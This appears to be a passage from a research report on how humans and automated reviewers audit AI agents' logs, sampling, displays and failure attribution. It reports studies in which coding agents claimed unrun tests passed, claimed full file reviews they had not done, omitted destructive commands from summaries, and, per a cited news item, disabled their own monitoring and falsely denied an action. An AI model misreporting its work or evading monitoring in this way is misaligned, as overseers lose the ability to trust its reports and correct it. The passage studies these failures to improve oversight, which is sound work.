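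No combination of model and task caused damage on every run. For 13 combinations that sometimes did, a reviewer who checked a single run would have missed the problem 80 per cent of the time on average. The most capable model caused damage on one task, in 16 per cent of its runs. A reviewer who checked five of those runs would miss the damage more than 40 per cent of the time, and would need to check 18 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

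### Close readings or quick ones

A reviewer also has to decide how long to spend on each run. As an invented example, suppose the reviewer has 40 hours and a large collection of runs, 2 per cent of them faulty.

| | Close reading | Quick reading |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Runs read in 40 hours | 20 | 240 |
| Share of faults detected | 90% | 30% |
| Expected number of faults found | 0.36 | 1.44 |
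| Chance of finding at least one | 30% | 76% |

The expected number is the number of runs read, times the share that are faulty, times the share of faults that a reader detects. Quick reading finds four times as many faults although it misses most of those it encounters. It stays ahead as long as

$$d_{\text{quick}} > d_{\text{close}} \times \frac{t_{\text{quick}}}{t_{\text{close}}} = 0.9 \times \frac{10}{120} = 7.5 \text{ per cent}$$

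where $d$ is the detection rate and $t$ the time per run. The share of faulty runs cancels out, so the answer is the same for rare faults and common ones.

Close reading looks somewhat better when real reading times are used. *MAADBench* (2026) collects figures from earlier datasets of agent errors. Annotators for one dataset spent about 27 minutes on each run. For another, the first reader took 35 minutes on average, and four rounds of verification brought the total to 115 person-minutes, so two hours is realistic if several people check each reading. At half an hour each, 40 hours would be enough for 80 readings. If those readings still caught 90 per cent of faults, the expected number of finds would be 1.44, the same as for quick reading.

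False alarms also narrow the gap. Suppose the quick reader wrongly flags 5 per cent of the runs that have no faults, and every flag requires a two-hour reading. The average time per run rises from 10 minutes to nearly 17. The reviewer gets through about 145 runs and can expect to confirm about 0.8 faults, which is still twice as many as close reading alone would find.

A good cue for choosing runs can matter more than reading speed. If a reviewer used tool errors or odd run lengths to pick 20 runs, and 10 per cent of them were faulty, reading only those 20 closely would find 1.8 faults on average, more than 240 quick readings of random runs would find. The reviewer would still need a separate random sample to estimate how common faults are in the whole collection.

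Random samples have to be fairly large even when they turn up nothing. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many clean readings would rule out a fault rate of 5 per cent or more. They arrived at about 75 for human readers, assumed to detect 80 per cent of faults, and about 120 for automated ones, assumed to detect 50 per cent. With a fault rate $f$, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ readings is

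$$(1 - fd)^n$$

which comes to just under 5 per cent in both cases. Using the invented detection rates above, ruling out a 2 per cent fault rate would take about 165 close readings, or 330 hours, against roughly 500 quick ones, or 83 hours. These sums treat every run as independent. Repeated attempts at one task can share a fault, so 75 runs of a single task would reveal little about the other 49.

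All of this assumes that a quick reading has some chance of catching each kind of fault. If what the reader sees contains no sign of a fault, no number of readings will catch it. With the faulty upgrade tool in τ-bench, for example, the agent may ask for the upgrade, see the new price and tell the customer that everything is done, and the conversation will look normal in every run. To catch the fault, a reader would have to see that the cabin in the booking had not changed. Extracts, summaries and timelines should therefore include the signs of known faults, and someone has to read a few full logs closely to learn what those signs are.

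## Coding agents' own summaries compared with their logs

A coding agent's summary of its own work is a broad account written by the party under review. Bucholtz was in a similar position when she transcribed Fred's talk and left out her own leading questions, but she could later correct herself because she had the tape. Reviewers need the log to check an agent's summary in the same way.

### Three records of one session

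In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' reports with their logs. Their data came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions from developers who installed a tool that logs their coding agents. The release they used has 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 83 per cent of the sessions.

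A session can leave three records. The plan is what the agent says it will do, in prose or a task list. The log is the sequence of tool calls it made, and the report is its final message to the user. To compare them, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each record to a sequence of six action types. The table's last column gives counts for an invented session in which an agent fixes a date format.

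| Type | What it covers | Invented session |
|---|---|---|
| READ | Inspecting files or searching | 12 |
| WRITE | Creating or editing files | 3 |
| EXECUTE | Running commands, tests or builds | 5 |
| NETWORK | Fetching something from elsewhere | 0 |
| ORCHESTRATE | Managing task lists and sub-agents | 2 |
| OTHER | Anything else | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, split each report into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, simple rules matched it to an action. The model tried to match the rest.

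### One action in eleven

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

$$\text{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \text{some claim in } R \text{ matches } a\}|}{|L|}$$

Here $L$ is the log and $R$ is the report. Suppose the agent in the invented session reports, "I edited three files to fix the date format, and all tests pass." The report contains two claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action, so omission is 1 − 2/22, or 0.91. A person would probably count all three edits and the test run as covered, which would lower omission to 0.82.

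Across 5,115 sessions, mean omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average. This average weights every session equally, and short sessions raise the share of actions mentioned. In the median session, the report mentioned only about one action in twenty.

The matching rule explains much of this omission. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A report with four claims could match at most four of the 59 actions, so its omission score could not fall below 0.93. The observed median was 0.949, so most reports were close to the best score their length allowed.

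Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted only the last message of each session as the agent's report. Developers often make several requests in one session and may get a summary after each, so some of the work missing from the last message may have appeared in an earlier one.

Their second measure is recoverability. The model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, with instructions not to pad the list with plausible guesses. They scored the list against the log with

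$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{list}} + n_{\text{log}}}$$

where $m$ is the number of listed actions that match the log by type, and the two $n$'s are the lengths of the list and the log. The mean score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. But $F_1$ also rewards a list for containing nothing wrong. In the invented session, a correct list of three edits and one test run would score 0.31 while covering 18 per cent of the log. If every item on a list is right, a score of 0.20 means the reader recovered only about 11 per cent.

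Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5 points). The difference is too small to help a reviewer pick out bad sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no relationship between recoverability and how far the agent had departed from its plan, but they did not test recoverability against later correction. They nevertheless write in the abstract that neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction.

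### Omissions that matter

Summaries are meant to leave out routine reads, so a high omission rate is not a fault in itself. The formula gives every action equal weight, so an unmentioned search counts as much as an unmentioned deletion. About 0.3 per cent of the actions in the collection (1,148) were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting a project's shared history. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not report how often summaries mention these commands, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

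The closest evidence is a small experiment in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), which ran 14 combinations of model and agent software 18 times each and compared the agents' final messages with their command logs. Parikh counted runs in which the agent ran a destructive command without mentioning it, claimed that tests passed without running any, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. The paper does not give separate counts for the three behaviors, so anywhere from none to all of these runs could have involved an unmentioned destructive command.

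An agent's reads can also matter when its task is to read files. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and asked 12 models to review the files. The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result. A log with only tool names and file names would not have been enough for this count, because an agent can list or search a file without seeing any of its contents.

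Agents left at least one file untouched in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 53 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review in its report, and in another 28 per cent it did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed 77 per cent, but their readers knew that the review still had to be finished.

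Smyth and colleagues designed long, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews and would probably be lower for ordinary tasks.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report drifts towards the plan when the agent does something else. They measured departure from the plan as

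$$\text{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. A second index compares the report's resemblance to the plan with its resemblance to the log:

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it made the edit and the tests pass (WRITE, EXECUTE). Two of the three planned steps happened, so divergence is 0.33. The plan contains both reported steps but the log contains only one, so the second index is +0.5.

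In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, mean divergence was 0.36. The second index could be calculated only for the 2,327 sessions that had all three records (plan, log and report). Its median was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose by 0.77 for each unit of divergence (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.90), and the rank correlation between the two was 0.55. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed the slope.

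Some of this relationship comes from the definitions. Take out of the plan the steps that the log does not match, and everything left appears in the log in the same order. The report can therefore match the plan better than the log only through the steps taken out, which gives

$$\text{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|}\,\text{Div}(P,L)$$

When an agent follows its plan exactly, the index cannot be above zero, whatever the report contains. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the negative median in that group as a sign that those reports follow the log, but the median could not have been positive. This limit matters less at high divergence, where they found the strongest drift. They could estimate how much of the slope is real by replacing the reports with ones from other sessions and measuring how much of the slope remains.

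The six action types are also coarse. If an agent plans to edit one file but edits another, both steps are classed as WRITE and the divergence is zero. A report that resembles the plan may still describe the result accurately. Divergence did not predict whether a developer later changed the code, so departing from a plan is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

### Claims the log does not support

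Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had hoped to measure how often reports contain false claims, but the check failed validation. They hand-coded 99 claims that the rules could not classify and compared their judgements with the model's.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 66 claims, but only 36 were accepted in the hand coding. Agreement between the two was far below an acceptable level (Cohen's kappa = 0.19), so no conclusion is drawn from the model's overall count. The hand-coded count cannot replace it because the sample left out the claims that were easy to match.

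*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) largely fills this gap. One author compared 435 reports from the same collection with the full record of the work before each report, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 per cent. They did not count claims they could not settle, so the true share in the sample may be higher.

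They also examined 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent reported "Done" after merging the changes and passing 225 tests, but it had pushed the result to the wrong place.

The table shows what is needed to expose different claims. The first example comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that others review before merging them into a project.

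| Claim in the report | What had happened | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent searched the test files but never ran them | The commands |
| "All clean" after a code check | The agent had filtered the output down to a line showing only that the check ran | The command and its output |
| Seven places now have a tooltip | In one of them the agent added supporting code but no tooltip | The contents of the edits |
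| The fix is "already on that PR" | The pull request had merged over an hour before the agent made the fix | Times, and the state of the pull request |

A reviewer would find none of these from metadata alone. Full commands are enough to find the first, but the reviewer may also have to check the system where the developers keep their code to find the last.

### Misreporting as developers see it

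In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 23 per cent involved inaccurate self-reporting. In one of these, a developer asked an agent to check every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

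That makes about 3,600 episodes of misreporting. Even if each came from a different session, they would affect only 18 per cent of sessions. Yang and colleagues found unsupported claims in single reports at twice that rate. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that developers miss many such claims or deal with them without comment.

Misreporting also grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. However, Tang and colleagues found no significant rise within either code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes on the command line, and command-line sessions came mostly from the later months, so the shift toward them may explain part of the growth.

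In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a bad report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and a median of 5.6 minutes of work by the agent. A few long cases raised the mean to 12.7 minutes.

### Using a report in an audit

An auditor can use a self-report as a list of claims to check. *LEDGER* (2026) describes software for this kind of review that links each claim to the actions and files behind it and to any test that checked them.

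Where a reviewer looks in the log depends on the kind of claim. About 63 per cent of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were about actions, which a reviewer can check by looking for the matching tool call. Another 32 per cent were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. To check these, the reviewer needs the step that verified the outcome, if there is one.

The remaining 5 per cent were about things the agent had not done. A reviewer can confirm such a statement only with a log that covers every tool the agent could have used. These denials can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had wrongly told its user it had not taken an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

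Claims of success deserve attention first. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the record did not support nine of the coding agents' reports, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. Because there were only 21 such reports, the true rate of false ones could still be as high as 13 per cent.

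Checking a report claim by claim also seems to work better than asking a general question about it. Yang and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-6 Astra, each report and the record behind it, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 60 per cent of those the annotators had identified. A version that listed the claims and checked each for known kinds of error flagged 87 per cent, with fewer false alarms. The researchers caution that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors.

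A reviewer who only checks a report's claims against the log can miss what the report leaves out. Suppose the agent that paid Harrow Paper's invoice had closed with "Paid Harrow Paper's invoice for 1,840.00." The log shows an accepted payment for that amount, so the reviewer would probably believe the claim and never learn that the supplier check had found a different account. To catch the omission, the reviewer also has to list the payments, deletions and failed checks in the log and look for each one in the report.

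## Three studies of people checking a web agent's work

A reviewer can overlook the decisive log entry even when it is on screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work and whether a better display helps them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

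The agent was part of Magentic-UI, a research system that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. Its display shows a run at several levels of detail. The user first sees a plan divided into steps. The agent's individual actions appear as text under each step, and the user can collapse them into a short summary. A panel beside the text shows the live browser and screenshots taken at regular intervals, and an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. The run ends with a final answer.

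### The full list of steps

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect their joint work with the agent. The counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
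| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Participants found the plans, reasoning text and screenshots wordy and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

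The recipe errors were harder to see because the agent had left out a step. In most cases, it never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the page. To notice these errors, as with the copilot's missing replies, a reader had to know that another action should have followed.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The ten wrong results therefore include both errors that people missed and errors that they noticed but could not correct. Every participant used the same display, so the study cannot show how many errors a shorter display would have prevented.

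### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three summaries of finished runs by hand. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could click on parts of a summary to open screenshots with the relevant details highlighted, and the full log was always available.

| Display | Contents | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
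|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Citation | A written justification of the answer, with links to evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. For example, a search for a Friday train ticket must show only Friday trains. An assumption is a choice the agent made along the way, such as deciding that a family buying museum passes would not bring guests.

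Each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have had the errors that were hardest to find. Participants also spent longest with the specification and went back to the full log eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from this extra reading.

Participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by citing the agent's process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

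A flowchart that shows only an agent's main actions lets a reader check the plan but not the details. It might show that the agent opened the right website, searched for the right product, compared the prices and did the arithmetic. A reader who would have taken the same steps has reason to approve of the plan, but couldn't tell from the flowchart if the agent had misread a price.

A flowchart can expose a bad plan. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required it to do. A summary of the process is reasonably good for finding missing steps but poor for finding steps that the agent carried out badly.

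The specification pointed the reader to the conditions the answer had to meet. It also showed what the agent had failed to find, and one participant ranked it first for that reason. Other participants felt lost without the order of events, and one complained that the context was "very torn apart".

On average, participants liked the original Magentic-UI display least but ranked it best for checking an answer. That ranking was only their opinion, because nobody in the second study had to judge an answer using only the original display.

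### Faster and more confident

The third study tested a combined display on 12 new people. The display kept the full log and added a specification. Each requirement in the specification had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the agent had contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The comparison display had the same log and screenshots without these aids. With each display, each participant judged two right answers and two wrong ones, and had about five minutes per answer.

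Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\nu - 1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation and $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom, a number slightly smaller than the number of observations. The term in brackets reduces the result a little because small samples tend to exaggerate it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

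For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The difference of 41 seconds is about two thirds of the standard deviation (62 seconds), or −0.65 after the correction.

| Outcome | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
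| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy was two extra correct judgements, both on right answers. People wrongly rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. The detailed results imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24.

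The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for speed includes zero, so the new display may not save any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study does not show that the displays are equally good. The interval for the rise in people's confidence only just excludes zero, and that result rests on 11 missed errors for each display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also calculated nine effects, and one of them could look this clear by chance.

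Twelve people are enough to discover that a problem exists. If a quarter of all users would make some mistake, the chance that at least one of 12 people makes it is about 97 per cent.

Comparing two displays would take many more wrong answers than the 24 in this study. Suppose a better display raised the share of wrong answers caught from 54 to 70 per cent, which would matter a great deal in practice. A simple comparison would need about 140 wrong answers per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement.

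The setting may also have hidden a difference between the displays. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which works equally well with any display. They also knew their job was to check, and half the answers were wrong. People whose agents are usually right would probably check less carefully, so both displays might be less effective in ordinary use.

### When the log itself is wrong

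In the second and third studies, the researchers deliberately reproduced the log's mistakes in the displays. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they ticked it. Software that builds a checklist from an agent's own account would often do the same. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the prominent green ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence, but they did not test a version without the ticks.

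In the pizza order, the log entry was the agent's description of what it had done, and the cart was the result. A longer description would not have helped the participant. The remedy is to also record the state of the cart and show which lines come from the agent and which from the website.

In the Santa Barbara handbook's terms, a tick beside a requirement is coding, although it looks like part of the record. If readers could see that the tick came from the agent's own claim, they would have a reason to open the screenshot.

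### Three later displays

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) linked an agent's answer to the web pages it was based on. They first labelled 96 runs by hand and found that a reader needed only about 25 per cent of the steps to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and abandoned searches.

Their program, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter, then reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place and highlights the evidence. In one run, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searched in nearby Highland Park. A user could see the wrong location on the reopened page and change it there.

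HANSEL found 86 per cent of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, but about one in six of the passages it highlighted was invalid, in some cases because the model had mistaken reasoning for content on the page. HANSEL also leaves out blocked pages and abandoned plans by design, so a reader might not learn that the agent had tried an official site, failed to get in and used a weaker source. But if an agent answers from memory without consulting any page, the reader sees a display with no evidence, which is a clear warning.

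Fourteen people did eight tasks each, using HANSEL for four and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other four. Both displays included the full list of steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to detect the errors and supply the right answers.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly people could find information in long logs. Their display visually separates reasoning, tool calls and results, and adds a timeline. Eight people answered questions about how an agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. Each used the new display for one log and a standard dashboard for another.

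In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had people review an agent's work during the run instead of afterwards. Their spreadsheet agent, PISTA, pauses after each step, explains it and shows the formula and cells involved. Users in a pilot found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check, so PISTA stops only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. A log viewer could group an agent's actions in the same way. Sixteen people compared PISTA with an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

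### Finding a fact, noticing an error and feeling sure

The results are easy to confuse because all of these displays seem to improve checking. The table lists the figure for the new display first.

| Study | Finding a fact | Noticing or correcting errors | Feeling sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Not measured | 13 v 13 of 24 wrong answers caught | 4.60 v 4.17 out of 7 |
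| Zhang and colleagues | Not measured | 19 v 17 of 28 wrong answers corrected | 6.05 v 4.82 out of 7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 90 v 145 seconds per question; 93% v 80% correct | Not measured | Not reported |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Not measured | 2.12 v 1.75 issues found per session | More trust, according to interviews |

Zhao and colleagues' result is good evidence for faster lookup, although one participant's score of 50 per cent pulled down the dashboard's average. But their participants had a specific question to answer and some guidance on where to look, while a reviewer searching for an unknown fault has neither. The relevant fact may also go unused even when it is in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, and that no agent acted on it in 88 per cent of those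 runs.

HANSEL users were faster as well as more confident. On tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds on average against 168. Their accuracy was 82 per cent against 75, but this difference was not statistically significant. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had carried them out correctly. The flowchart seems to have encouraged the same mistake.

The spreadsheet result is harder to interpret because the count of issues includes some that PISTA itself detected. Participants gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, so they probably understood the work better. But they completed about the same share of the task with either agent (53 and 50 per cent). One participant who trusted PISTA more felt less need to be thorough.

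Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people should take part in decisions during a run instead of reviewing the result afterwards. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of timing, because PISTA's users also had explanations and formulas that the other group lacked. Giving people the same step-by-step material after the run would have tested the claim more directly.

Another experiment followed each check from start to finish. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In 71 cases, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. For example, one billing program ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

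| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. Most failures came early, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. Once there was evidence that revealed a defect, people usually understood it. Although they were testing code rather than reading logs, the same stages apply to a reviewer who has to decide which log entries to compare.

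Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they didn't), though they presumably spent some of that time on the repair.

Caution may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

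Problems may be harder to recognise in a live web task, where a bad click can look like any other. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised web agents under four arrangements, which differed in how much users delegated and how closely they were involved. The arrangement more reliably affected how often users encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected those actions once visible. Arrangements based on planning had fewer problematic actions, but users were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. Interviews suggested that users also had to recognise when their judgement was needed.

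An operator choosing a log viewer should therefore test it on old runs, some with known errors and some without, and count the errors each reviewer catches and the false alarms they raise. Asking reviewers which viewer they prefer, or how sure they feel, could lead the operator to choose one that makes them more confident but doesn't help them find errors.

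## Automated reviewers given more or less of the log

The people who checked web agents found full logs tedious and missed errors that were on their screens. A language model can read every line of a log, and it costs much less than a person's time, but it can still misidentify where a run went wrong. Researchers have measured how often this happens by asking models to find the error in logs of failed runs.

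### Finding the step that caused a failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset built from 184 failed runs. In each run, a team of agents tried to answer a question that took several steps of research or calculation. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled the team for that question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and their logs have between 5 and 130 steps.

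Each log has a label for the agent responsible and another for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A mistake that did not change the result does not count.

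Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels. They were at first unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of the labels and settled those by discussion. Some labels are therefore matters of judgement, and a good reader could disagree with them.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model read a log:

- **Whole log at once.** The model receives everything and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model sees the log grow one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
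- **Binary search.** The model sees the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half and repeats the process until one step is left.

The methods use very different numbers of tokens on a log of 128 steps. The last column gives each method's average on the Magentic-One logs.

| Method | Calls to the model | Steps of text read | Tokens used in the experiment |
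|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 1 | 128 | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 7 | 254 | 34,659 |
| Step by step | up to 128 | up to 8,256 | 87,720 |

Binary search takes seven calls because halving 128 steps seven times leaves one. It reads 128 steps, then 64, then 32 and so on, for a total of about twice the length of the log, which matches the token counts. Reading step by step uses many tokens because each call repeats all the earlier steps. In the experiment it used only five times as many tokens as reading the whole log once, presumably because the model often stopped early.

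The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when it was not given the right answer to the team's question.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |

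Reading the whole log was clearly best for naming the agent. On the short logs, every method did worse than guessing at finding the decisive step. On the Magentic-One logs, the three methods found between two and five decisive steps each, too few to rank them. Giving the model the right answer to the question helped on the short logs, where step-by-step reading then found the decisive step 25.5 per cent of the time.

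Accuracy fell as the logs got longer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in identifying the decisive step. Some of this decline occurs because longer logs have more steps to choose from. A random guess is right 10 per cent of the time on a ten-step log and less than 1 per cent on a 110-step one. Long runs may also have subtler faults. To isolate the effect of length, a test could pad one run with irrelevant steps and check whether the model still found the same fault.

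An automated reviewer that misses the exact step can still be useful. On the Magentic-One logs, a reviewer given the whole log came within five steps of the decisive one 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a reviewer that read step by step. A person who read five steps either side of the suggested one would therefore often find the decisive step among them. All three methods also correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall, although they were often wrong about individual runs.

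### Why halving a log can lose the fault

Binary search works on a sorted list because one look at the middle shows which side to search. A log isn't sorted in this way, so the reader has to judge which half contains the mistake. The method never returns to a half it has rejected, so all seven judgements must be right. If each were right 90 per cent of the time, all seven would be right only 48 per cent of the time ($0.9^7$).

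Each choice also removes evidence. Suppose an agent planning a trip reads at step 12 that a museum is closed on Mondays, then books tickets for a Monday at step 100. A reader needs step 12 to recognise the mistake, but choosing steps 65 to 128 removes it, so the booking looks normal. The Westwind recording would have the same problem, because the captain's briefing and the wrong altitude are about twenty minutes apart.

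A reviewer that reads the log step by step keeps the earlier evidence but can't see later steps, so it can miss a mistake that becomes apparent only from its consequences. It also stops at the first step it flags, so a false alarm prevents it from reaching any later fault. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of sound steps, it would have only a 30 per cent chance of reaching a fault at step 60 ($0.98^{59}$).

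### Newer readers

Results from 2026 are much better. The table gives the percentage of decisive steps found in the two parts of Who&When.

| Reader | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StepFinder, as first published | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| StepFinder, in a later test | 22.9 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 46.4 | 22.4 |
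| Claude Opus 5, step by step | 42.4 | 25.9 |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 29.3 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

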